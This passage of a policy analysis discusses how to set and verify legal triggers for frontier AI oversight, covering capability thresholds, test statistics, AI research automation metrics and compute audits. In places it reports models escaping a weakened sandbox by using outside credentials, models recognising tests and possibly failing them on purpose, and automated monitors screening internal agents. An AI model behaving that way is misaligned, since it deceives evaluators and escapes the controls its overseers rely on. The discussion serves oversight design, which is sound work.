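|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2026 | CB-1: meaningful help for someone with a basic technical background | CB-2: replaces rare expert talent | Publishes test results; its September system card summarises them separately from its policy's risk areas |
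| OpenAI, 2025 | High: meaningful help for a novice | Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the work without people | High: automates whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and use of valuable flaws. Critical: does so against many hardened critical systems, or carries out novel attacks given only a goal |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Help for actors with low to medium resources that adds expected harm on a severe scale | Covered by the same test of expected harm | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale |

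Anthropic and OpenAI agree closely on biology. Both separate a novice making a known weapon from an expert making a new one, as Karnofsky did. A legislature could probably base a common standard on that division, but the wording would need to be more precise. In 2024 Karnofsky found that phrases such as "meaningfully improved assistance" left a lot of room for interpretation, and the companies' definitions still rely heavily on the word "meaningful". One tester might call a model's help meaningful if it saves a novice a week of reading, while another might require a higher success rate in the laboratory.

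A threshold also needs a baseline, because a model adds little risk if it only repeats what a search engine would find. Painter says companies often ask whether a test measures this added risk or only shows that a model is competent. The FRONTIER Act would write a baseline into law by defining catastrophic risk to cover weapons assistance that is "not otherwise publicly available", according to the Office of Rep. Trahan.

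Companies can also change their thresholds. Anthropic has issued five versions of its policy this year, from 3.0 on 24 February to *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) on 8 July. In May it revised the threshold for novel weapons to "better track the threat model of concern". The earlier text concerned help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing, according to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' terms. Under the new text, a model meets the threshold only if it could stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a weapon.

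Anthropic calls this a clarification, but the new version looks harder to meet. A model that made such a team much faster without replacing a leading specialist could have met the old threshold but would not meet the new one. The change may well be sensible if such specialists are the bottleneck. But a law that referred to "CB-2" without defining it would have let the company change the law's scope in May.

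### Crossed, or not ruled out

Testers can show that a model has an ability much more easily than they can show that it lacks one. A single clear success proves that the model can sometimes do the task. After a series of failures, testers have to ask how often the model could still succeed. To be 95 per cent confident that its success rate is below p, they need n failures in a row, where:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

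To rule out a success rate of 10 per cent or higher with 95 per cent confidence, testers need 29 failures without a success. For 1 per cent, they need 299, which is impractical when each attempt is a novice working in a laboratory for weeks. The calculation also assumes that the tests drew out the model's full ability. A model given poor tools could fail 1,000 times at a task it could do with better ones.

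Painter therefore separates two kinds of company report. Exploratory reports describe what a model did in some tests. Reports of the second kind support an upper limit on the model's capabilities, because the testers raised the difficulty until the model began to fail. Only the second kind supports a claim that a model is safe because it is not capable enough, and Painter saw companies' public statements becoming more like the first kind in 2025.

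In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High for cyber risk, a classification it made as a precaution. On 7 August, it announced that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* (2026) named Astra as OpenAI's first model at that level.

A law triggered when a developer could not rule out the Critical level would have applied from 7 August, and one that required a positive finding would have applied from 1 September. The 25 days in between are enough for a good deal of internal use. The February precaution raises a similar problem, because OpenAI could have argued under a law requiring a finding of High that it had never made one. Legislators should specify whether the duty begins when a developer cannot rule out a capability level or when it finds that a model has reached that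 level.

The notes in *CB Threat Models* record that Claude Mythos Preview had probably crossed CB-1, one of Anthropic's biology thresholds. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, also dated 1 September, Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that the model had CB-1 capabilities but fell short of CB-2. The company kept the biological safeguards it had used for the previous model.

In November it reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.2. Mowshowitz quotes the results of the tests behind that conclusion in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Teams of experts used the model to work on scenarios, one of which concerned bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. Of the 16 participants in the bacteriophage scenario, 13 thought they could not have finished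 within 16 hours without the model. But no report to date has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model often cited loosely relevant literature and overestimated how new its ideas were.

These results support Anthropic's decision. The model saves experts a lot of time, but the threshold is about replacing the best experts, who are valuable mainly for the judgement that the model lacked. Graders and participants estimated the time savings, which is weaker evidence than a comparison with teams working unaided.

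Mowshowitz agrees that the model did not cross CB-2, but complains that nobody has said what score would count as crossing it. If the next model scores 4 for feasibility and saves 25 days, Anthropic could reasonably decide that it crossed the threshold or that it didn't. A public trigger should state in advance what combination of results would meet it, for example a feasibility score of at least 6 in two of three scenarios. The authority should be able to depart from it only by giving written reasons.

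### A network attack and a laboratory trial

The strongest public evidence on cyber attacks comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI built a cyber range, a simulated company network for models to attack. A complete attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over. Claude Mythos Preview completed all 32 in 3 of 10 runs, and a later version did so in 6 of 10.

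With only ten runs each, the success rates are uncertain. The first result is compatible with a true rate of about 7 to 65 per cent, and the second with 26 to 88 per cent, so the apparent doubling could be chance. This uncertainty hardly affects the main finding, because both versions completed the whole attack several times. An attacker could also try again. With a 30 per cent success rate, five independent attempts give an 83 per cent chance of at least one success.

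The range has no defenders watching the network and no penalty for setting off alarms. The results therefore show that the model can take over a poorly defended network by itself, which would meet a threshold worded in those terms. They do not show that it can defeat a hardened target such as a well-defended bank, and OpenAI's Critical level refers to hardened targets.

Hong and colleagues tested people instead of using a simulation. They randomly assigned 153 novices to attempt laboratory tasks with either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. Together, the tasks represented the work of producing a virus from its genetic material. In the group with AI, 4 of 77 people (5.2 per cent) completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6 per cent) in the internet-only group.

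The trial found no benefit from AI, but it had too few successes to rule one out. The 95 per cent interval for the difference in success rates runs roughly from 9 percentage points worse with AI to 6 points better. At the upper end, AI would have raised the success rate from 6.6 per cent to nearly 13 per cent. The trial would have needed about 320 people in each group, four times as many as it had, for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling.

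The models in the trial also date from mid-2025, so the results can neither confirm nor refute Anthropic's judgment that its 2026 models have CB-1 capabilities. The trial is still valuable evidence against assuming that a model with a high score on biology questions can make a novice competent in the lab. Some of the difficulty lies in handling cells and equipment, which a written test does not measure.

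Based on AISI's result, an authority could find that a model had crossed a cyber threshold for weakly defended networks. It could not determine from the trial by Hong and colleagues whether a current model has crossed a biological threshold. On this evidence, the stricter biological duties would begin if the law requires developers to rule out the danger, but not if it requires proof of danger.

### How the tests fail

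Saturation is the most visible failure. When a model scores near the top of a test, the test can no longer measure how much better the next model is. Anthropic has a benchmark of 1,829 published software vulnerabilities, and Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6 per cent of them, against 81.3 per cent for Opus 5.5. A later model that also found the remaining 190 or so would score only 10.4 percentage points higher, however much more dangerous it was.

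Writing harder tasks is slow and expensive. Painter describes RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems that METR designed to take an expert an eight-hour day. By early 2025, models already did about as well as the experts did in their first two hours. He expected that developers would soon have to show that their safeguards worked, rather than argue that their models lacked dangerous capabilities. A staged law can treat a saturated test as a failure to rule the capability out, because otherwise the indicator would stop moving just as the danger became serious.

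Weak elicitation produces falsely low scores. In the expert exercise with Mythos 5.2, teams reported serious operational problems that were not necessarily due to the model's abilities. Some involved the product they used to reach the model and how it handled tools. A determined attacker would fix such problems, so the exercise may have understated what the model can do. A regulator should ask how much time, money and skill went into the test and compare these with what the attacker named in the threshold would have. It could also pay an independent team to try to beat the developer's score. If the team gained 20 points in two weeks, the developer's score was a poor estimate of the model's upper limit.

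Some models can also tell that they are being tested. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 said it suspected a test more often than any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic concedes that this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) had already noted, as a limit of its assessment, that models might recognise tests more often than the company believed.

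This problem affects one of the card's most encouraging results. Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to isolate a model from other systems. Most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, compared with 21 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 39 per cent for Mythos 5. The model may have become much better behaved. It may also have recognised more often that it was being tested, and the percentages alone are not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

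A model that recognises a test can distort measurements of its ability as well as of its behaviour, which the sandbox scenarios test. Suppose a model can complete 60 per cent of a set of attack tasks, but recognises half of those as tests and deliberately fails them. It would score 30 per cent and stay below a 50 per cent threshold. Testers can look for this by making tasks resemble real work, training the model to do its best on similar tasks, and examining its internal workings. Anthropic also monitors models during training and reviews transcripts of their use inside the company. None of these methods guarantees an accurate score, which is another reason to include a margin.

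Finally, developers mostly assess their own models. According to a participant in the forum discussion *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic's 2024 policy had staff write a report arguing that a model did not cross a threshold, which the chief executive and the official responsible for the policy then approved or rejected. Requiring a positive argument is good, but the people judging it worked for a company that would lose money if they rejected it.

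Outside review helps when reviewers see enough of the evidence. AISI, METR and a firm called Frontier Design tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before its release. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) recounts that METR also read the unredacted version of Anthropic's August assessment of AI research, and thought the public text understated how much that research had sped up. A reader with only the public text could not have reached that judgment. Reviewers therefore need a legal right to the full evidence. A legislature that relies on voluntary access should expect companies to withdraw it when a dispute becomes expensive.

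### Scope defined by capability

Most American bills use compute to decide which models they cover. One bill, described in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, applies above 10²⁶ operations, and changing that definition would require a joint resolution of Congress. Two other measures use capability.

President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directs agencies to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model has reached that level, after consulting other officials. Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other trusted partners. Participation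 is voluntary, and the order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence or clearance.

The second is Senator Mark Warner's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, which he introduced in July. It covers any model that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" high performance at tasks that seriously threaten national security, economic security, or public health or safety. A new Artificial Intelligence Risk Board within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would decide which abilities count.

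| | Executive Order 14409 | Warner's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Abilities covered | Cyber | Any that pose a serious risk to national or economic security, health or safety |
| Who sets the level | National security agencies, in a classified process | Risk Board of officials and outside experts |
| Access for testing | Voluntary, up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Mandatory, at least 21 days before release |
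| Penalty for refusing | None | At least $100,000 a day, after a seven-day chance to comply |
| Power to block a dangerous model | None | None |

The bill's scope is much wider than the order's. The bill would cover a model that could help a novice obtain a pathogen but was poor at hacking, while the order would not.

However, before releasing anything, a developer needs to know whether the duty applies, and the bill makes that hard to work out. The words "could be modified" set no limit on the effort involved. If a year of further training by a large team counts as modification, the duty could cover a great many ordinary models. The Board would be set up within 90 days of enactment and meet within 120, but it would set its own timetable for the evaluations. Until it finished them, each developer would have to guess what "high" performance meant.

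*From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), an analysis by the law firm King & Spalding, identifies further gaps in the bill. The bill doesn't make release depend on the NSA finishing its tests, say what happens if testing takes more than 21 days, or provide a way to settle disagreements over results. A developer could hand over a model, learn on day 20 that the model could disable power stations, and lawfully release it two days later. The NSA could only offer guidance, which the developer would be free to ignore.

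The firm thinks the bill is unlikely to pass in its current form before this Congress ends. It is still useful as a design for an early stage, because it would give the government experience with testing before a later law attached heavier consequences to the results. The bill should direct the Board to publish a provisional list of abilities and pass levels by a fixed date, and should narrow its definition of "modified" using a stated amount of money or compute.

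### The cost of unpublished criteria

*The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the agencies finished the voluntary framework under the executive order by the 1 August deadline, but that the White House would not disclose its contents. The White House had still not published the framework on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

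There are good reasons to keep some of this secret. Developers could train their models on published test questions, which would make the scores meaningless. The tests might also reveal which attacks the United States can carry out or fears most. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* adds that the framework gives the government an early look at new capabilities, including offensive ones that it would want to keep private anyway. The column also suggests that there may be little to hide yet because the science is young.

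These reasons justify keeping the test questions secret, but not the level of ability that brings a model within the framework. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) points to export controls, where the government has long published thresholds for encryption and computer hardware so that companies could work out their obligations, while keeping its assessment methods classified. A threshold for AI might be "completes an attack on a defended company network without human help in at least two of ten attempts". A developer could test for that itself without seeing the government's test network.

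Secrecy makes planning difficult for developers. A company that does not know the threshold can't tell whether to allow 30 extra days before a release, and it may learn the answer only after it has promised the model to customers. Dean Ball, who helped write the administration's AI plan in 2025, complained that the administration's requirements "change constantly and are always a secret, even to the administration itself". *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) quotes the remark in its account of a month in which the government forced the suspension of Claude Fable 5. Ball was about to join OpenAI, which is subject to these requirements, but other developers would have the same difficulty.

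Errors are also harder to find. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and judges models against it, and that no qualified outsider can catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, act as independent assessors. These centres already have cleared staff and secure facilities, and they do not depend on money from AI developers. Cleared agencies would still make the final decision.

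In a staged scheme, the greatest drawback of a secret threshold is that nobody outside the process can tell whether it has moved. Suppose officials secretly set the threshold at 40 points in August, a leading company's model scores 45 in October, and they raise the threshold to 50. The public would see only that the model was not covered. Congress could not safely tie heavier duties to a secret threshold, because officials could delay the next stage indefinitely without announcing a decision. It could require the agencies to publish the threshold and every change to it, and to have an outside assessor confirm each year that the classified tests still measure the ability the published threshold describes.

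## Measuring how much AI speeds up AI research

Compute thresholds and capability tests describe individual models. Some of the strictest proposed duties, such as Amodei's 60 to 90 day wait, are tied to AI research automation, meaning AI's role in its own development. Companies have begun to publish figures on this, but the figures measure different things, so one can be high while another is low.

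### Why the strictest duties depend on it

Forecasts based on past trends can be too slow if AI speeds up research, because human researchers set the pace of most of those trends. Suppose a test score is 40 and rises by 2 points a month, and the next governance stage begins at 64. Officials would expect to have twelve months to prepare. If AI doubles the pace after three months, the score would reach 64 after seven and a half. A government that needs the full year would be four and a half months late, and its other triggers might also come early for the same reason.

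Oversight inside the companies could also weaken. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, warn that safety research may speed up less than capabilities research because safety is harder to measure. AI systems also produce more code and experiments than people can check, and staff who stop doing the work themselves may lose the knowledge they need to spot errors. But AI could instead strengthen oversight, since it can give researchers more time for it and leaves more detailed logs than people do.

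A duty that begins at a model's release would miss much of the speedup, because companies use new models internally first. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) point out in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that recent high-profile incidents involved models not yet available to the public.

### Four measures that come apart

People who say that AI is speeding up AI research may mean any of these:

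- the share of new code that AI writes;
- the share of research tasks that AI leads while people supervise;
- the speed-up on a fixed task, or how much sooner a researcher finishes the same piece of work with AI;
- the acceleration of overall progress, or how much faster models improve than they would without AI's help.

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, explains most of the difference between them. If AI makes part of the work faster and leaves the rest alone, the speed-up of the whole is:

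speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

Here p is the share of the original working time that AI affects, and s is how many times faster that part becomes. If AI makes 80 per cent of the work ten times faster and leaves 20 per cent unchanged:

1 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 ÷ 10) = 1 ÷ 0.28 ≈ 3.6

Even if AI instantly did the tasks that take up 80 per cent of research time, research would go only five times faster, because people would still need the same time for the rest.

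The share of code that AI writes can be even more misleading. Suppose a team spends 30 per cent of its time writing code, and AI writes 80 per cent of that code ten times faster. AI speeds up only 24 per cent of the team's work, so the team's overall speed rises by less than 30 per cent.

When a team works 3.6 times faster, AI progress speeds up by less than that, because research also needs computing power for experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) weights each input to research by its share of spending. It cites an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of training models. With that weight, total research effort rises by a factor of about 1.5, the cube root of 3.6.

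Better algorithms are also only one source of progress. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year and training compute quadruples, effective compute grows twelvefold. If the extra research effort makes algorithmic progress 1.5 times faster, efficiency grows about 5.2-fold a year and effective compute about 21-fold. The doubling time of effective compute then falls from 3.3 months to 2.7, so overall progress is only about 1.2 times faster, even though AI has made most of the researchers' tasks ten times faster.

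These inputs are illustrative, and a company with plenty of spare compute for experiments would gain more. The calculation also ignores that better models would speed up research further. Even so, a law that refers to "a tenfold speed-up" without saying which measure it means could apply years earlier or later than lawmakers intended.

### What the companies report

Bodkin and colleagues note that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all say that AI writes at least 75 per cent of their new code. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of code has become the bottleneck at Anthropic, as Amdahl's law predicts. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that each engineer was merging roughly eight times as many lines of code per day by the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. But lines of code are a poor measure of how much faster the research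 is going, because AI may write a hundred lines where a person would have written twenty.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that measuring this requires evidence from inside AI companies. In September 2026, Anthropic published a prototype measure based on such evidence, the Anthropic R&D Automation Index. It uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI works with no human in the loop). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises.

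According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives the starting point as 1 per cent in March. Anthropic based these figures on internal records such as Slack messages, and used its own models to make the ratings.

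The rise is too large to come from rounding, and it shows that Anthropic's staff now delegate work they used to direct closely, but it doesn't measure how much time they save. If Claude did its 26 per cent of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go 1.35 times faster. The gain could be higher, because Claude also helps with most of the remaining work.

The share can also rise without people doing any less work. Suppose a team continues to carry out 100 analyses a month and has Claude lead another 35 that would not have been worth a person's time. If every analysis counts equally, Claude leads 26 per cent of the total. A regulator would have to know how the index weights small tasks against large ones to use it as a trigger.

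Anthropic's figures on monitoring may matter more for oversight. In August, about 30,000 agents were working on its main internal platform at any one time. An automated monitor screened every action and blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people saw about 50 of them, or one in 2,000. People can't supervise this much work directly, so oversight depends on how well the automated monitors choose what to escalate.

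OpenAI has used a named milestone instead of a percentage. On 6 September 2026, it announced in *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention.

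The definition of the intern covers tasks that someone has already specified, so OpenAI could meet it while people still made all the decisions about what to study. Ramez Naam, in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. Use of agents could still be growing, because a company can spend months handing its models work they could already do.

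### The twofold threshold

Anthropic also has a threshold for overall progress, a sustained twofold acceleration, and has found no such acceleration. Overall progress is the right measure for a strict trigger because officials have to keep up with its pace. But METR estimated in November that AI was helping Anthropic's models improve nearly twice as fast, which is close to the threshold.

To measure acceleration, a company has to estimate how fast its models would have improved without AI's help. If they used to gain 12 points a year on some index and now gain 24, part of the difference may come from larger training runs or new staff. Requiring the acceleration to be "sustained" adds a delay. If a company waited a year to confirm that the doubling had lasted, its models would make two years' worth of progress at the old rate before it declared the threshold crossed.

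Staff surveys are a common substitute, and they have a poor record. METR (2026) found that the evidence in the automated research section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support the conclusion. The staff survey had too few participants and its questions were coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that Anthropic overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation.

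The risk report covered Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models, so METR's criticism of Anthropic's method doesn't show that later models have crossed the threshold. The criticism is still a good reason not to base a trigger on a survey run by the company the trigger would restrict.

### What agents do with an open question

Most tests of AI research ability give an agent a number to improve, such as the time needed to train a small model. Agents now beat human experts at some of these tasks. Choosing a hypothesis and recognising a dead end are harder to score automatically.

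Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, devised what they call a shadow evaluation to test this. They took the central research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, further credits for computing, and web access. Because the papers were unpublished, the agent couldn't look up the answers. The original authors, who had spent months on the same question, then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

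The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both of the agents' papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed sensible directions, then tested them on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as findings. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. When AI reviewers pointed out flaws in the research design, the agents mostly added caveats.

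Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the studies with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software and saw nearly all the same failures, so poor software is less likely to explain the result. The study still covers only two papers. The graders also knew that AI had written the submissions, and they may have preferred their own approach. Stronger models have appeared since, so the results are already a poor guide to what the best agents can do.

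The study is more compatible with OpenAI's claim about its research intern than it may seem, because an agent can complete a well-defined task of several days and still fail when it has to decide which tasks are worth doing. In terms of Amdahl's law, this judgement is part of the work that AI hasn't yet sped up. Anthropic has some evidence that AI's judgement is improving too. Cunningham and colleagues report that Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people in 64 per cent of Anthropic's comparisons in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for Claude models released in 2025.

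### When acceleration would sustain itself

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating without any growth in staff or chips. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. It is a weaker condition than an intelligence explosion, in which capabilities would in theory become infinite within a finite time. Even fully automating research wouldn't guarantee self-sustaining acceleration, because new ideas may become harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them.

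Their condition multiplies the links in the loop from better algorithms to better models and back to research:

return to research × research gain per index point × index points per unit of efficiency > 1

They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year, so they set the return to research at 1. Past models suggest that the last factor is about 6.5, so each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. For progress to continue at the same pace without more people or chips, those 4.5 points must roughly double research effort, which is an increase of about 15 per cent per point. A larger increase would accelerate progress.

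To see how large the gain has been, they compared Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. Studies from that time did not clearly show that AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic's staff later reported that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9 per cent per point:

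4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09

The paper concludes that the loop is probably not self-sustaining yet but is getting stronger. This is a reasonable best guess, but small changes to the inputs can reverse it. For example, if the whole fourfold gain came in the last 8 of the 16 points, the recent rate would be 19 per cent per point, above the 15 per cent threshold. The paper also cites an estimate that algorithmic efficiency now grows tenfold a year. Using that figure and leaving the others unchanged lowers the threshold to about 7 per cent, which is below the average rate of 9 per cent over all 16 points.

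Other corrections point the opposite way. The authors think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and it describes people's productivity, which is only one input to research. If labour has a weight of one third, as in the earlier calculation, a fourfold gain for staff raises total research effort by about 3 per cent per point.

Even a real acceleration may not last. Suppose that training a model involves two processes with equal costs, and AI can improve only one of them. Overall efficiency can then at most double, however good AI becomes at that half. Progress would speed up for a while and then stall, a pattern that has been called a growth spurt. A regulator who saw only the first six months could easily mistake it for the start of a much larger acceleration.

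AI progress might also accelerate more in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, than in other work. An index that gives those subjects heavy weight would then overstate the overall acceleration. But this narrow progress could matter a great deal for public safety if it included finding software flaws.

A legislature doesn't need to wait until the feedback loop of AI speeding up AI research is self-sustaining before it acts. Even with a loop well below that level, a developer could work twice as fast, and that alone would halve the time officials have to prepare.

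### From published figures to a trigger

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics and advise using them together, because each can mislead on its own. Several would suit a staged scheme:

| Metric | What it could show | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Trials that compare people with AI systems | How well AI does real research tasks | Takes much more effort than a survey |
| How researchers spend their time | Whether people have moved from doing the work to checking it | Needs time-tracking software |
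| How the company divides its compute | How much goes to research, and how much of that to AI agents | The company decides what counts as research |
| Capital's share of research spending | Whether spending is moving from people to machines | Also changes with chip prices and pay |
| AI use in high-stakes decisions | Whether people still make the most important choices | Someone has to define "high-stakes" |
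| Incidents in which AI subverts research | Whether oversight is keeping up | Counts only the incidents that someone detects |

They suggest that governments confidentially collect the figures on compute, capital, high-stakes decisions and subversion, and perhaps publish only industry totals. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* favours public disclosure so that outside researchers can study the trends. Anthropic has urged other developers to publish figures like its own, according to Yeni Şafak's *Claude now leads 26% of Anthropic AI research*.

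Bodkin and colleagues note that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has said what value of its metrics should trigger a limit. The think tank IFP proposes an if-then rule in which policymakers would identify the kinds of automated research that pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. A company that passed a threshold would have an incentive to move resources elsewhere, for example to new applications of existing AI.

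Choosing the threshold's value is the hard part. Bodkin and colleagues cite a survey of 25 AI researchers, 14 of whom ranked automated AI research as a serious or primary risk. The researchers doubted that anyone could define a useful red line for it. One complained that a more concrete line would be further from the danger people fear.

Bodkin and colleagues propose to test people's understanding instead. Independent auditors would choose a piece of research, such as a change to how a model is trained, and ask the people responsible to explain it without AI's help. The staff would need to understand the design and the code's behavior thoroughly, but wouldn't have to explain the model's inner workings beyond what the field knows. If they failed, work on that piece would stop until they understood it. Repeated failures would suspend the team's right to release anything.

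This has a clear advantage over the index because a team either can or can't explain its work, and that result directly determines the consequence. It would also identify a company whose staff approve code they haven't read. But it doesn't measure speed. A team could pass every audit while its models improved three times as fast as before, so a scheme intended to address lead time would need another trigger.

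### Checking a limit on research compute

If a stage limited automated research, officials would need a way to see what companies used their chips for. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* starts with a simple option, a temporary pause on improving frontier models. A government could enforce the pause by requiring companies to use their compute to run existing models.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe how to check a partial limit. Their proposal of 17 November has four steps:

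1. The company logs every use of its chips, including who started the job, on which chips, for how long, and with what code or data.
2. It converts the hours on different chips to a common unit and sorts the jobs into those that advance capabilities and those that don't, using both AI and human reviewers.
3. It publishes the division, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error and short descriptions of, say, 30 randomly chosen projects from the group that it says do not advance capabilities.
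4. An outside auditor verifies the result.

In one example, a company under no limit spends 66 per cent of its compute on capabilities research. Under the limit, that share falls to 20 per cent, and serving customers takes 51 per cent. The capabilities share includes any work that advances capabilities, even if it also improves safety, and the part of customer use that the company feeds back into training.

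The random sample would help detect large-scale mislabelling. If a tenth of the compute in the supposedly harmless group were actually used to advance capabilities, a sample of 30 projects, drawn in proportion to compute, would have a 96 per cent chance of including at least one such project. If the share were 2 per cent, the chance would be only 45 per cent. To detect the mislabelling, the auditor would also have to recognise the project from its description.

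Dean and Larsen concede that the basic method is not robust against a company determined to cheat. They argue that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6 per cent even then, but they have not demonstrated this in a trial at a large developer. If the figure means 6 per cent of total compute, a company with a limit of 20 per cent could be using 26 per cent. For a company with 100,000 A100 chips running at 40 per cent of their rated speed, 6 per cent of a year's computation is about 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than twice the EU's compute threshold.

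The log's main weaknesses are that it could miss work done on chips outside the company's accounts and that the company could label research that advances capabilities as something else. Executives might also mislead the auditor, or staff might mislead the executives. Dean and Larsen would therefore put the disclosures first in the safety framework that California requires and later in a channel that carries real legal liability, such as financial reports. Liability would give a chief executive a strong reason to check the figures before disclosing them.

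A limit on the share of compute used for research also weakens as companies buy more chips. Cutting the share from 66 to 20 per cent reduces research compute by a factor of 3.3. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI chip capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. A company that grew at that rate would regain its original research compute after one year, and would have better algorithms to run on it. To make the limit last, a legislature would have to cap the amount as well as the share, or lower the share over time.

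### What outsiders cannot verify

Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much developers spend on running AI for their own research, though such spending is probably the most direct sign of automation. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Without the starting share, outsiders can't tell whether it rose from 0.01 to 1 per cent or from 0.5 to 50 per cent. Data on training compute since 2024 are also scarce, which makes it uncertain how fast algorithms are improving inside the companies.

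Outsiders also cannot check how Anthropic divided its research compute between safety and capabilities work, or whether the week it sampled was typical. In that week, in July, about 6 per cent of its research compute went to safety work, as did 12 per cent of the compute for research that AI itself carried out. The company calls these figures conservative because it counted work as capabilities work if it served both purposes equally.

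Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to admit embedded evaluators, which would make the index easier to audit. If the index counts tasks equally, evaluators could rate a random sample of about 300 tasks themselves and estimate, to within 5 percentage points, the share that Claude leads. They would need the original work records as well as the company's summaries, and they shouldn't rely on Claude for the ratings.

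Such samples would not show how fast the company would be moving without AI. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly assigned amounts of labour and experimental compute and comparing their progress, but they admit this would be expensive. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The answers would show where managers see bottlenecks, but they would still be estimates by company employees.

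## Estimating when a threshold will be crossed

Officials have to start preparing before a trigger is met, so they need to forecast when it will be met. Most published forecasts of AI capability are based on METR's time horizon, which has a longer record than most other measures and has grown at a fairly regular rate.

### How METR measures a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that the model completes at a stated success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tracks the results.

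METR first times people on each task. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to work as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts. If one person needs 2 hours and another 8, the task counts as 4 hours long. The model then attempts each task six times. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, which falls from near 100 per cent on short tasks towards zero on long ones. It can be written as:

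success rate = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵇ)
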